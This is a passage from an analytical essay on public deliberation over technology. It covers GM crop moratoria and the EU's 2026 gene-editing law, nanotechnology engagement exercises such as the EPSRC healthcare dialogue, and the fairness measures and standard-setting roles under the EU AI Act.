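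A crop can therefore pass the safety test in Norway and still be rejected. Several of these questions resemble the ones that PABE participants asked. But the Act leaves the answers to officials and ministers, with advice from a public board. They decide, for example, whether "benefit to society" means cheaper food or the survival of small farms.

On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters supported a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially, against the advice of government and parliament. Environmental, consumer and farming groups had campaigned for the ban. Their arguments were largely about what kind of farming the country should have. They said that GM produce served neither consumers nor Swiss farmers, and that a pause would let farmers improve their organic methods and marketing (CORDIS's *Switzerland votes in favour of five-year GM ban*).

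Yet the ban's defenders, before and after the vote, also presented it as a way to allow time for risk research. In 2009 the government proposed an extension, mainly so that a national research programme, NRP 59, could finish first. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) adds that neither farmers nor consumers urgently needed GM food. Every canton supported the extension, as did the farmers' organisations, but researchers opposed it. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*, the programme ran from 2007 to 2011 with a budget of 12 million Swiss francs. It covered economic benefits and social acceptance as well as safety.

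NRP 59 reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. It also concluded that Swiss farmers could grow GM and conventional crops side by side under suitable rules, but would gain little financially from the GM crops then available. If missing safety evidence had been the only reason for the moratorium, these results should have weakened support for it. But Parliament kept extending it, most recently in June 2025, until the end of 2030. The moratorium still allows field trials and the sale of GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

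It seems likely that many Swiss people did not want the crops at all, and that both sides could accept research as a reason for delay. The programme's economic findings suggest another explanation, since a country loses little by banning a crop that would barely be profitable.

In 2015, the EU also began to accept reasons other than risk. Until then, governments had to claim that a GM crop was dangerous in order to refuse it. Directive 2015/412 lets a member country ban the cultivation of an EU-approved GM crop on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects, as long as those grounds do not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk.

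During a transition period, governments could ask the company to exclude their territory without giving a reason, and the request took effect unless the company objected. Seventeen countries and parts of two others did so, and no company objected. This eased a long deadlock, but without the public argument about goals that critics of risk framing hope for.

| Place | Grounds for refusal beyond safety | Who decides | Commercial growing |
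|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2004 | None in the approval rules | Ministers, on scientific advice | None |
| Norway, since 1993 | Social benefit, ethics, sustainability | Government | None |
| Switzerland, since 2005 | Whatever persuades voters or parliament | Voters first, then parliament | None |
| EU, since 2015 | Land use, farm policy, social and economic effects | National governments | Little, mostly in Spain |

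Farmers in all these places grew few GM crops or none. Britain's safety-based system led to the same result as Norway's broader one, so the reasons a law allows for a decision may affect how honestly people argue more than they affect the outcome. Four cases are too few to establish this, and all four places were rich enough to afford to do without the crops.

### Were the refusals a mistake?

Defenders of the risk approach can point out that it answered the safety question well. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Beckett's statement, as recorded in the House of Lords Hansard, cites a review that found no verifiable ill effects after people and animals had eaten GM products for seven years. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that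 the GM crops on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, although it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem for farming.

These reviews count against the view that the public's unease was evidence of a danger scientists had missed. They covered crops that regulators had approved, so they do not show that every rejected crop would have been safe or that the checks were unnecessary.

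Refusing the crops also meant giving up their benefits. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies from around the world. They found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. The Swiss programme suggests that European farmers might have gained less.

The most bitter argument about harm from delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists announced in 2000. They had engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone.

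Their estimate assumes that the rice was available from the early 2000s, which the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and other critics dispute. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had trouble producing varieties that yielded as well as the ones farmers already grew. The critics argue that these technical problems, rather than opponents of the crop, caused much of the delay. The estimate also depends on how many families would have eaten the yellow rice, and on how many of them would have received vitamin supplements anyway.

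Protest and regulation caused some of the delay. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. The country approved commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024. The cost of opposition was therefore probably above zero and below the published figure, but nobody has a sound basis for a more precise estimate.

Marris and colleagues noticed as early as 2001 that promoters of Golden Rice hoped it would make GM crops in general more acceptable, and that some campaigners attacked it because they feared this might work. The focus groups praised the idea of using GM crops against hunger but doubted that companies would do so. "GM Nation?" and the Swiss referendum let participants express their values, but families short of vitamin A, who had the most to lose, had no say. European attitudes could still affect what those families' governments allowed.

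The GM case is therefore much better evidence of a hidden conflict over values than of good decisions. ACRE's former chair, the focus groups and the repeated Swiss extensions all suggest that people were arguing about more than safety, but they don't show that people chose well, even by their own standards. Klümper and Qaim found that GM crops had cut chemical pesticide use by 37% on average, with larger reductions for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones. Someone who opposed every GM crop because they wanted less spraying may have known what they valued but been wrong about how to achieve it.

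### The EU's 2026 rules

In June 2026 the EU adopted a law on plants bred with newer methods, such as gene editing. These methods can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place or add genetic material from plants it could cross with. The law came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission.

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, and GM law no longer applies to them. Category 2 covers all the others, which still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels.

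Some gene-edited crops that tolerate weedkiller are equivalent enough to conventional plants to qualify for category 1, but at Parliament's request the law excludes them, along with plants edited to produce a known insecticide. The insecticide rule fits an ordinary risk assessment fairly well, since such plants can also harm pollinators. The herbicide rule is harder to explain by the plant's genes. The stated reasons are that careless use can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", and that the EU aims to reduce pesticide use. GM law does not restrict a conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance, even though it could cause the same problems, so the exclusion looks partly like a choice about what kind of farming the EU wants.

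Other parts of the law go beyond safety. Developers of category 2 food and feed plants can get a faster risk assessment if the new traits might make farming more sustainable. Organic farmers cannot use category 1 plants until the EU has considered whether the plants fit the principles of organic production. Companies can patent the plants, but the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists safeguards for affordability and fair access. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed. ACRE had no remit to consider worries about corporate control.

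Beringer's question about combined effects still has only a partial answer. If breeders cross two category 1 plants by conventional means, the offspring need no new check, because the law treats them like the offspring of any other crops. National governments can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, on the ground that growing GM crops has "strong national, regional and local dimensions", but they cannot ban the cultivation of category 1 plants. From July 2028, farmers in countries that have refused GM crops for decades will be able to plant category 1 gene-edited varieties. The seed will carry a label but the food need not, so shoppers who want to avoid these plants may have to buy organic.

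## Did early public debate about nanotechnology change decisions?

After the GM dispute, several governments wanted to hear what the public thought of a new technology before companies had products to sell. They tried this with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Britain, the United States and France held public discussions between 2005 and 2010, but only one of the four best-known exercises had a traceable effect on a decision.

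### Fear of another GM dispute

Around 2000, governments were promoting nanotechnology as the next industrial revolution. Some early fears were extravagant, such as the "gray goo" scenario described in The Conversation, in which tiny machines turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves. The ETC Group, a campaign group that had opposed GM crops, was worried about actual products. According to Kearnes and colleagues, in 2003 it asked governments to "declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" and to start a global evaluation of the materials' social and economic effects as well as their safety. No national government agreed to the moratorium.

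The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and an environmental campaigner, and it held two workshops with members of the public. In 2004 the group recommended a public debate "at a stage when it can inform key decisions", before opinions became entrenched. It also advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until scientists knew more about them.

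The US Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in November 2003, and it became law the following month. One clause required the federal research programme to provide for public input through regular discussions, such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, "as appropriate". It did not require any agency to act on or reply to what the public said.

The British think tank Demos supplied the theory for early public debate. In *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis proposed moving debate "upstream", to the point where scientists and funders are still choosing what to work on. They wanted public scrutiny of "the assumptions, values and visions that drive science". Britain's committee on GM releases, by contrast, had judged crops that companies had already developed. *Upstream engagement* came to mean public discussion of a technology before the main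 research and investment decisions are made.

Marris and Rose (2010), in *Open Engagement*, connect upstream engagement to a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its direction but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of upstream engagement can answer that people don't need to predict the effects of research to ask what it is for. But people still need something definite to discuss, and that was hard to find with nanotechnology.

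### Discussion without a decision

| Exercise | Who took part | Format | Decision it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK, Halifax, 2005 | About 20 local people | Eight evening sessions with six expert witnesses | None in particular |
| National Citizens' Technology Forum, US, March 2008 | 74 people at six sites | Weekend meetings, with online sessions in between | None in particular |
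| Healthcare dialogue, Britain, spring 2008 | 88 people in four cities | Two workshops in each city | The topics of a £15 million funding call |
| National debate, France, October 2009 to February 2010 | Anyone; about 3,000 attended | 17 planned public meetings and a website | National policy on nanotechnology |

Greenpeace UK and a nanoscience centre at Cambridge University sponsored NanoJury UK. The jurors asked for support for uses in renewable energy, safety tests and plain labels for products containing nanoparticles, and more openness about public spending on research. The funders and organisers had chosen nanotechnology as a topic, while the jurors had chosen another, the exclusion of young people. *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* criticises nanotechnology as a topic remote from the jurors' everyday lives. It is hard to find a government decision that the jury changed.

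The American forum discussed human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve healthy people's bodies or minds. University researchers ran it with federal research money. All six groups worried about weak regulation and unequal access, and they generally thought treating illness should come before enhancing the healthy. The organisers reported that the share of participants who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%. The forum was close to what Congress had described in 2003, but no agency had promised to use the forum's recommendations, and they had no clear effect on policy.

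Richard Jones, a physicist who advised research funders, reports in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* that the British exercises produced fairly consistent results. People were excited about medicine and renewable energy but uneasy about toxic particles and about who would control the technology. Jones also found that organisers were sometimes unclear about what an exercise was for, which made it easy to suspect them of adding "a gloss of legitimacy" to decisions that others had already made.

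### A choice among six medical uses

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in Britain, asked the public a more specific question. It planned a call for research on nanotechnology in healthcare and needed to narrow the subject. Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology* shows that the council decided to consult the public before choosing a focus. Academics, doctors and companies helped draw up six options. In spring 2008, 22 people in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea discussed the options with scientists and social scientists, and council staff attended.

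Participants gave the highest priority to preventing disease and diagnosing it early, because they thought the information would help people change how they live. Drugs that target diseased tissue, and so have fewer side effects, came second. Participants were most uneasy about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically. Jones said in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (Corbyn, 2008) that scientists were excited by theranostics but the public thought it gave "too much control to a gadget". Participants were also lukewarm about using nanotechnology to discover new drugs, because they thought it would mainly benefit drug companies. The remaining options were surfaces that kill germs and materials that help the body repair itself.

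The council's call covered early diagnosis and targeted drug delivery, the public's first two choices. Picking two of the six options at random would have had a one in 15 chance of producing this match. The council's expert advisers did not choose at random, and they might have preferred the same two areas anyway. But the scientists were enthusiastic about theranostics, so it is fairly likely that the public affected the result.

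Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, objected to the claim that the council had closed off an area of research, because scientists could still apply for theranostics money outside this call and the public's views had been one contribution among several. Corbyn (2008) reported in *Special deliveries get smaller* that the £15 million came from a £50 million nanoscience programme. Participants were not choosing whether to spend the money on something other than nanotechnology, and about a dozen experts made the final recommendation. The most detailed account of the exercise, Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), is by Jones, who sat on the exercise's steering committee and so had some reason to think well of it.

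Even so, this is the best evidence from nanotechnology that public debate can influence a decision about ends. Participants objected to theranostics because they wanted control over their own health, and a safety assessment would not have picked this up. Their report also warned that too much caution could make the field stagnate, so they were not hostile to new technology. The council told applicants and reviewers about the participants' hopes and concerns, although Jack Stilgoe of Demos said the real test would be how different the funded projects looked.

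### The French debate

In France, seven ministries asked the national commission for public debate to organise a debate on nanotechnology, which opened in October 2009. The commission is an independent body that usually handles projects such as motorways and power lines. Protesters, including a Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, shouted down speakers at several meetings. The organisers cancelled some later meetings and moved others online or behind closed doors.

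The protesters thought the government had already made its decision, and they had some reason to. A large nanotechnology centre had opened in Grenoble in 2006, and the government had announced a new investment programme a few months before the debate. The best-known measure that followed was a compulsory register, but it did not result from the debate, because a law of August 2009 had committed the government to compulsory reporting two months before the debate began. Since 2013, companies have had to report any nanomaterial that they make, import or distribute in France in quantities of at least 100 grams a year.

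The main investment decisions had therefore already been made, although the government had not settled every rule or use. By stopping the meetings, the protesters silenced people who might have agreed with them about the investments.

### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Many supporters of nanotechnology expected people to favour it once they knew more. Polls seemed to support this, because the few people who said they knew a lot about nanotechnology were also the most positive about it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* summarises an experiment that tested the idea on about 1,850 Americans. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave some participants balanced information about possible benefits and risks and gave the others none, then asked both groups whether the benefits or the risks would be greater.

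The researchers also measured people's values on two scales. One ran from *individualist* to *communitarian*, based on whether people thought individuals or the community should be responsible for people's welfare. The other ran from *hierarchical* to *egalitarian*, based on how far people accepted differences in rank and authority. People at opposite ends of these scales gave similar answers without the information, but their answers diverged when they were given it. Kahan (2009) estimates that the share who expected more benefit than risk rose to over four-fifths among people with individualist and hierarchical values, and fell to under a quarter among those with communitarian and egalitarian values.

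The experiment also explained the polls. People with pro-technology values were more likely to have already read about nanotechnology, so their values probably accounted for both their knowledge and their approval.

This result is evidence against the hope that neutral information will settle a dispute about a technology, but it is weaker evidence against public deliberation. Kahan's subjects read a short text alone and answered at once, whereas EPSRC's participants questioned experts and compared specific uses over two workshops. But nobody measured the values of EPSRC's participants, so their clear ranking does not show that discussion overcomes this kind of division.

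John Gastil, one of Kahan's co-authors, expected attitudes to divide as they had over nuclear power or climate change if nanotechnology became more prominent, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*. It never did, so his forecast remains untested.

### From purposes to particles

While the public exercises covered control, fairness and purpose, regulators concentrated on whether nanomaterials were toxic. They had good reason to study toxicity. For round particles of the same material, surface area per gram is inversely proportional to diameter, so particles 10 nanometres wide have 100 times as much surface per gram as particles 1,000 nanometres wide. Chemical reactions happen at the surface, so a weight of material that is safe as coarse particles might not be safe as fine ones. In 2008, researchers in Britain found that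 long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation in mice much like the early effects of asbestos.

The safety problem was mostly one of uncertainty in the strict sense, because toxicologists knew which harms to look for but had no firm basis for estimating their probabilities. Existing laws on chemicals, cosmetics and workplaces gave officials ways to respond. Since 2013, for example, the EU has required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterial ingredients with the word "nano". Shoppers can then avoid them for any reason, but the rule does not address who benefits from nanotechnology research or whether anyone should use it to enhance healthy people.

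Even the narrower question of safety received uneven attention. *Nanotechnologies* (2010), a review of the British evidence, found gaps and duplication in publicly funded safety research, partly because academics did not find some of the work challenging enough. Wynne (2025) sees a wider pattern in which institutions accept public engagement but confine it to "the most downstream issues of risk and security". The EPSRC dialogue was an exception, because the council asked people which uses they wanted while it was still deciding what to fund.

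### Why was there no public outcry?

According to The Conversation, environmental extremists carried out a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers. But there was nothing like the consumer revolt over GM food.

One explanation is that engagement worked. Andrew Maynard, who co-wrote the article in The Conversation, helped to coordinate the US government's work on nanotechnology safety. According to the article, discussion among scientists, campaigners, companies and officials laid the foundation for the technology to thrive. It may have persuaded companies to take toxicity seriously and so prevented an accident that would have alarmed people. But NanoJury UK, the American forum and the EPSRC dialogue together involved fewer than 200 members of the public, so they cannot have reassured whole countries directly. French shoppers did not turn against nanotechnology either, even though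 France had the most turbulent debate.

Another explanation is that nanotechnology reached most people in dull products such as sunscreen, stain-resistant trousers and tennis rackets. Priest (2009), in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology*, argues that it lacked the "cultural resonance" of GM food, even though scientists might consider some of its dangers equal or greater. Nanotechnology was also hard to oppose as a single thing. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience*, describes it as a "socio-political project" rather than a new scientific field. Campaigners could uproot a GM crop, but the word "nanotechnology" covered work in physics, chemistry and materials science that had little else in common.

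The grand promises also faded. Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* says that the excitement of 2003 to 2006 gradually "fizzled out". As pictures of particles and tubes replaced those of tiny robots, people had less reason to argue about a transformed society.

Dull products and faded promises explain the calm better than public engagement does, because they also account for it in places that held few public discussions. Both could be true, and early safety work may have helped too. Upstream engagement, as Demos proposed it, aimed to open the direction of research to public influence, so calm is the wrong measure of its success. A funder could achieve that aim while provoking a fierce argument.

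### Tait's criticism of upstream engagement

Joyce Tait, who studies innovation and risk regulation at the University of Edinburgh, argued in a 2009 article that upstream engagement could damage decisions about science. In *The governance of science*, Tait (2010) warns that if public engagement steers research without anyone weighing the evidence on risks and benefits, decisions will shift with the latest events and media campaigns. Tait also asks when one group's values should be allowed to restrict other people's freedom of choice, as when opponents of GM crops prevent willing farmers from growing them.

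Lyall and Tait (2019), in *Beyond the Limits to Governance*, add several objections to early public engagement. Because nobody can foresee what early research will lead to, participants end up discussing remote possibilities as if they were imminent. Committed campaigners can fix a negative image of a technology, such as nanotechnology, before it has any products, while ordinary citizens go unheard. Engagement can also weaken the role of elected politicians, who, unlike participants, are accountable for the decision.

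Tait and the critics of risk framing agree on part of what went wrong with GM crops. Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops*, says that campaigners invoked "risk" to gain leverage in political debates that had very little to do with risk. Kearnes and colleagues blame regulators for leaving people no other language, whereas Tait blames precautionary laws and the groups that exploited them. Lyall and Tait also want people to be able to discuss values openly, without having to present them as scientific evidence. Tait proposes "rules for engagement", which include standards for evidence and an expectation that people will try to accommodate other views.

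The nanotechnology exercises support some of these objections. The American forum discussed enhancements that mostly did not exist, and in France a determined minority stopped other people's discussion. But the jurors in NanoJury UK supported some uses of the technology even though Greenpeace co-sponsored the exercise, and EPSRC's participants, recruited to reflect the population, rejected excessive caution. Campaigners seem to have the most power over meetings that anyone can attend, and organisers can reduce that power by selecting participants instead.

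Marris (2015), in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*, offers a different diagnosis based on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for useful purposes. Marris argues that scientific institutions promoted public engagement because they feared the public would obstruct the field, but never opened the field's promised benefits to debate. In a British dialogue in 2010, 129 people asked questions such as "What is the purpose?" and "Why do you want to do it?" The institutions took these questions as a request for stronger safety rules and for scientists to show good intentions. On this view, the public has had too little influence to be blamed for bad decisions.

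Stirling replies to critics of public engagement in general that it need not aim for consensus. Participants can map several directions for research and the political consequences of each, then leave the choice to open politics. This answers much of Tait's concern about elected politicians. It also suggests an answer to the objection about foresight, because funders also have to choose a direction without knowing more about the future than anyone else. Their ignorance is a reason to keep several options open, and it does not show that experts alone should choose.

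Some critics think upstream engagement changes too little. Lawrence, writing for the campaign group Corporate Watch, compares it to a corporate social responsibility exercise. The comparison seems unfair to EPSRC but fits several of the other cases, in which people spent days discussing a technology but their discussions weren't linked to any decision.

### Lessons for AI

In 2023, Maynard and Sean Dudley, both of Arizona State University, published a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* on what AI could learn from nanotechnology, and summarised it in The Conversation. They found AI development much more exclusionary than nanotechnology had been, because the White House was consulting company chiefs and the Senate was hearing mainly from technical experts. They recommended engaging "early and often" with people who may not understand the technical details but can understand how the technology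 would affect them.

The record supports the recommendation to engage the public better than it supports the historical claim behind it. EPSRC's participants, who had no technical training, noticed something about theranostics that enthusiastic scientists had overlooked or thought unimportant. But the successes Maynard and Dudley list, such as consensus standards and partnerships among organisations, mostly involved experts and organised groups. There is little evidence that engaging the wider public caused nanotechnology to thrive.

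In *Good governance as a response to discontents*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) studied 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and drew six lessons from earlier technologies in general. They recommend balanced participation, a more active state, social goals beyond economic growth, international cooperation, closer attention to the existing ethics of computing, and "Responsible Innovation". In Responsible Innovation, researchers try to anticipate the effects of their work, involve the public and change course in response. Funders and scientists have applied it to nanotechnology, among other fields, but mostly in individual projects and laboratories.

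Ulnicane and colleagues warn that well-organised business interests can capture forums meant for the public. A more basic difficulty is that a public body that consulted citizens about the direction of frontier AI would usually have no budget to redirect. EPSRC could act on what people told it about nanotechnology because it controlled the money and had not yet decided how to spend it. Ulnicane and colleagues cite an estimate that five technology companies control the vast majority of AI development, so a public body would need legal powers over the companies, or their agreement, to act on what citizens said.

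The quiet reception of nanotechnology is also a poor guide to how people will react to AI. Making Science Public noted in 2018 that AI already inspired the public imagination and drew both extravagant hopes and fears. Governments that expect a public dispute over AI can still use EPSRC's method for the AI they pay for. A health service could ask patients to compare several uses of AI before it signs a contract. It might learn, as EPSRC did, that patients welcome a machine that informs them but not one that also acts for them.

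## Who makes the value choices under the EU's AI Act?

The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, giving the European Union legal power over the companies that build AI. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for uses it classes as "high-risk". It also requires chatbots and some other systems to be identified as AI, and adds no new duties for most of the rest.

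The Act classes systems that select or rank job applicants as high-risk. Their *providers*, the companies that develop them, must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to protection from discrimination. Almost everyone agrees that a hiring system should treat men and women fairly, but people disagree about what fair treatment is, and the Act does not specify how to measure it.

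### Two measures that conflict

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for an engineering job. Forty of the men and 20 of the women are suitable, and the employer has time for 30 interviews. Under *equal opportunity*, suitable men and suitable women have the same chance of an interview. Under *demographic parity*, the employer interviews equal shares of all male and all female applicants.

| Measure | Men invited | Women invited | Share of all men and women | Share of suitable men and women |
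|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 10 | 20% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
| Demographic parity | 15 | 15 | 15% and 15% | 37.5% and 75% |

All 30 people invited are suitable in both cases, so a test of accuracy cannot show which list is better. The employer could satisfy both measures only by inviting some unsuitable women as well. That would fail a third measure, *equalised odds*, which also requires unsuitable men and unsuitable women to have the same chance of an invitation.

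Someone who thinks that women have had less access to engineering courses may prefer demographic parity, while someone who thinks an employer should consider only present ability may prefer equal opportunity. Facts matter too, because if the system learned what "suitable" means from managers who underrated women, more than 20 women may be suitable, and better data could correct the count. But if the groups differed even after the correction, people would still have to choose between the measures.

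### Who decides what is fair in hiring?

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Parliament and governments | That hiring is high-risk, and that providers must check their data for bias |
| European Commission | What to ask of the standards bodies, and whether to accept their work |
| Standards bodies | Which tests and documents are enough, and possibly which measure to use |
| Provider | Whatever the standards leave open |
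| Outside assessor | Nothing, because the Act lets providers of hiring systems assess themselves |
| Employer | Whether to use the system, how to set it and when to overrule it |
| Court | Whether a particular applicant suffered unlawful discrimination |

The legislators settled the broad questions. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent it, but *Standardised bias?* points out that much of the technical detail is left to standard-setting. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions is "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who decides this, but in practice the provider usually does. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, studied earlier drafts of this rule and preferred a test of what is reasonable, partly because it makes the values involved more transparent.

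The standards come mainly from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. A standard that the Commission requests and lists in the EU's Official Journal becomes a *harmonised standard*. Providers don't have to follow it, but if they do, authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU has long used this method for products such as toys but, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, had never before used it to certify respect for fundamental rights.

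Courts can overrule a provider's choice, because older equality laws still apply. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German state of Bremen could not automatically prefer women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that took each man's circumstances into account. A system that enforced demographic parity automatically might therefore be illegal, even if the provider chose it to prevent discrimination. But a court acts only after someone complains, and rejected applicants seldom know how a system ranked them.

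### Rights need interpreting before anyone can measure them

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the fairness problem affects the whole Act. The Act protects fundamental rights by managing risks to them, so someone has to decide what counts as a violation and how serious it is. Rights are deliberately abstract so that they can apply to new situations. People who agree that a right matters can therefore disagree about what it requires, which is a form of normative ambiguity.

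Dignity is the hardest case because nobody has developed criteria for it that are precise enough for a risk assessment. Under one influential interpretation, treating a person as a mere object for other people's goals violates their dignity. A hiring system evaluates applicants by patterns in data about other people, often without taking anything else about the applicants into account. Whether this violates their dignity depends on what respect for an individual requires.

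Part of privacy is easier to measure, because engineers can calculate how hard it is to pick out one person in a dataset. But German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to develop their own identity without worrying about what others may infer from their data. A system could score well on anonymity and still make people afraid to speak freely.

There are many ways to measure non-discrimination, but using any of them means assuming that an automated system should make or shape the decision. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal that ruled against automated credit decisions. The tribunal objected to using protected characteristics on their own and to judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about others. Adjusting error rates between men and women would not meet the second objection. Their last example, the common good, is even vaguer, and they doubt that the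 Act protects it. For instance, the Act does not require anyone to consider how the benefits and risks of AI are shared across society.

They also think measuring a right can change what people take it to mean. If regulators adopt one fairness measure, companies may come to treat a good score as fairness itself. A numerical scale also makes some level of violation seem tolerable. The right balance of errors also varies between fields. Doctors usually try hardest to avoid missing a disease, while criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting an innocent person.

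Normally, legislators or senior courts decide when one right may give way to another right or to a public interest. They ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the cost to the right is proportionate. Orwat and colleagues argue that the Act leaves much of this work to standards bodies, providers, outside assessors and the organisations that use AI. These are mostly private, and nobody elected them to interpret rights. A provider of hiring software, for example, weighs job applicants' rights against its own profits, and is unlikely to conclude that an employer should use no AI at all.

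Orwat and colleagues regard even the decision to regulate by level of risk as a value choice. The Commission considered giving people the same protections whatever a system's risk level. It thought this would enforce existing rights law more effectively but rejected it because of the cost to companies and authorities. Orwat and colleagues want democratic bodies to settle such questions, after public debate, before delegating tasks to anyone else.

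Their argument about who decides is convincing, and the hiring example supports it. Their argument about tolerated errors is less convincing, because human recruiters discriminate too, and refusing every system with a known error rate could leave applicants worse off. Their remedy also has a practical limit, which they partly recognise. Fairness means different things in a hospital and a courtroom, so no parliament could write one definition for all high-risk systems. A parliament could set a measure for hiring, but it would have to do the same for many other uses.

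### Standards bodies tend to avoid the question

Orwat and colleagues fear that engineers in technical committees will settle moral questions. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, expect the committees to leave these questions unanswered. They studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards the European bodies can draw on.

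In the 2000s, ISO considered writing a standard on companies' social responsibility that auditors could certify. An advisory group of businesses, unions, campaigners and others warned that ISO lacked the authority to set social obligations, which the group saw as the job of governments. ISO published guidance instead, and nobody can be certified against it. ISO's 2021 report on bias in AI describes several fairness measures but does not define fairness, because it depends so much on context. Organisations can be certified against ISO's 2023 standard for managing AI, but they set their own requirements for the quality of their data. A hiring company could earn a certificate for a careful process without showing that the results were fair by any particular measure.

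If the European bodies do the same, the provider will choose between the two lists of 30 candidates. Laux and colleagues propose that standards instead require "ethical disclosure by default". Providers would run a common set of tests and give the results to employers, applicants, campaigners, courts and regulators, who could decide what was acceptable in each case. For the engineering job, the provider would report every percentage in the table above. This would reveal the choice without making engineers responsible for it. But the employer would probably still make the first decision, and applicants would have little bargaining power unless a regulator or union acted for them.

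The same researchers had already criticised the draft Act for treating AI as "trustworthy" if experts consider its risks acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) note that developers would make most of those judgements themselves under the draft. Outside assessment would not fully solve this. Providers pay the *notified bodies*, private organisations that check some high-risk systems, and can generally choose which one to use, so a body that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

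By late 2026, the standards bodies had settled little of this. On 19 October the Commission announced the listing of the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work, so it does not settle which applicants should get interviews.

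The Commission had told the standards bodies to include experts on fundamental rights. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research institute, reports that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to civil society groups taking part. The work takes a lot of time, the process is hard to follow, and industry dominates it. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

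The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were not ready. Providers of hiring systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect. Elected legislators approved the delay, but partly because private committees had missed their deadlines. Until the duties apply, job applicants have to rely mainly on older equality and data protection laws.

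### What legislators banned outright

Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to job applicants. An employer therefore cannot use AI to score how nervous candidates look in a video interview, even if the scores are accurate.

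In 2026 the legislators added another ban through the Digital Omnibus. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It was not in the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, so it came from the negotiations between Parliament and the governments.

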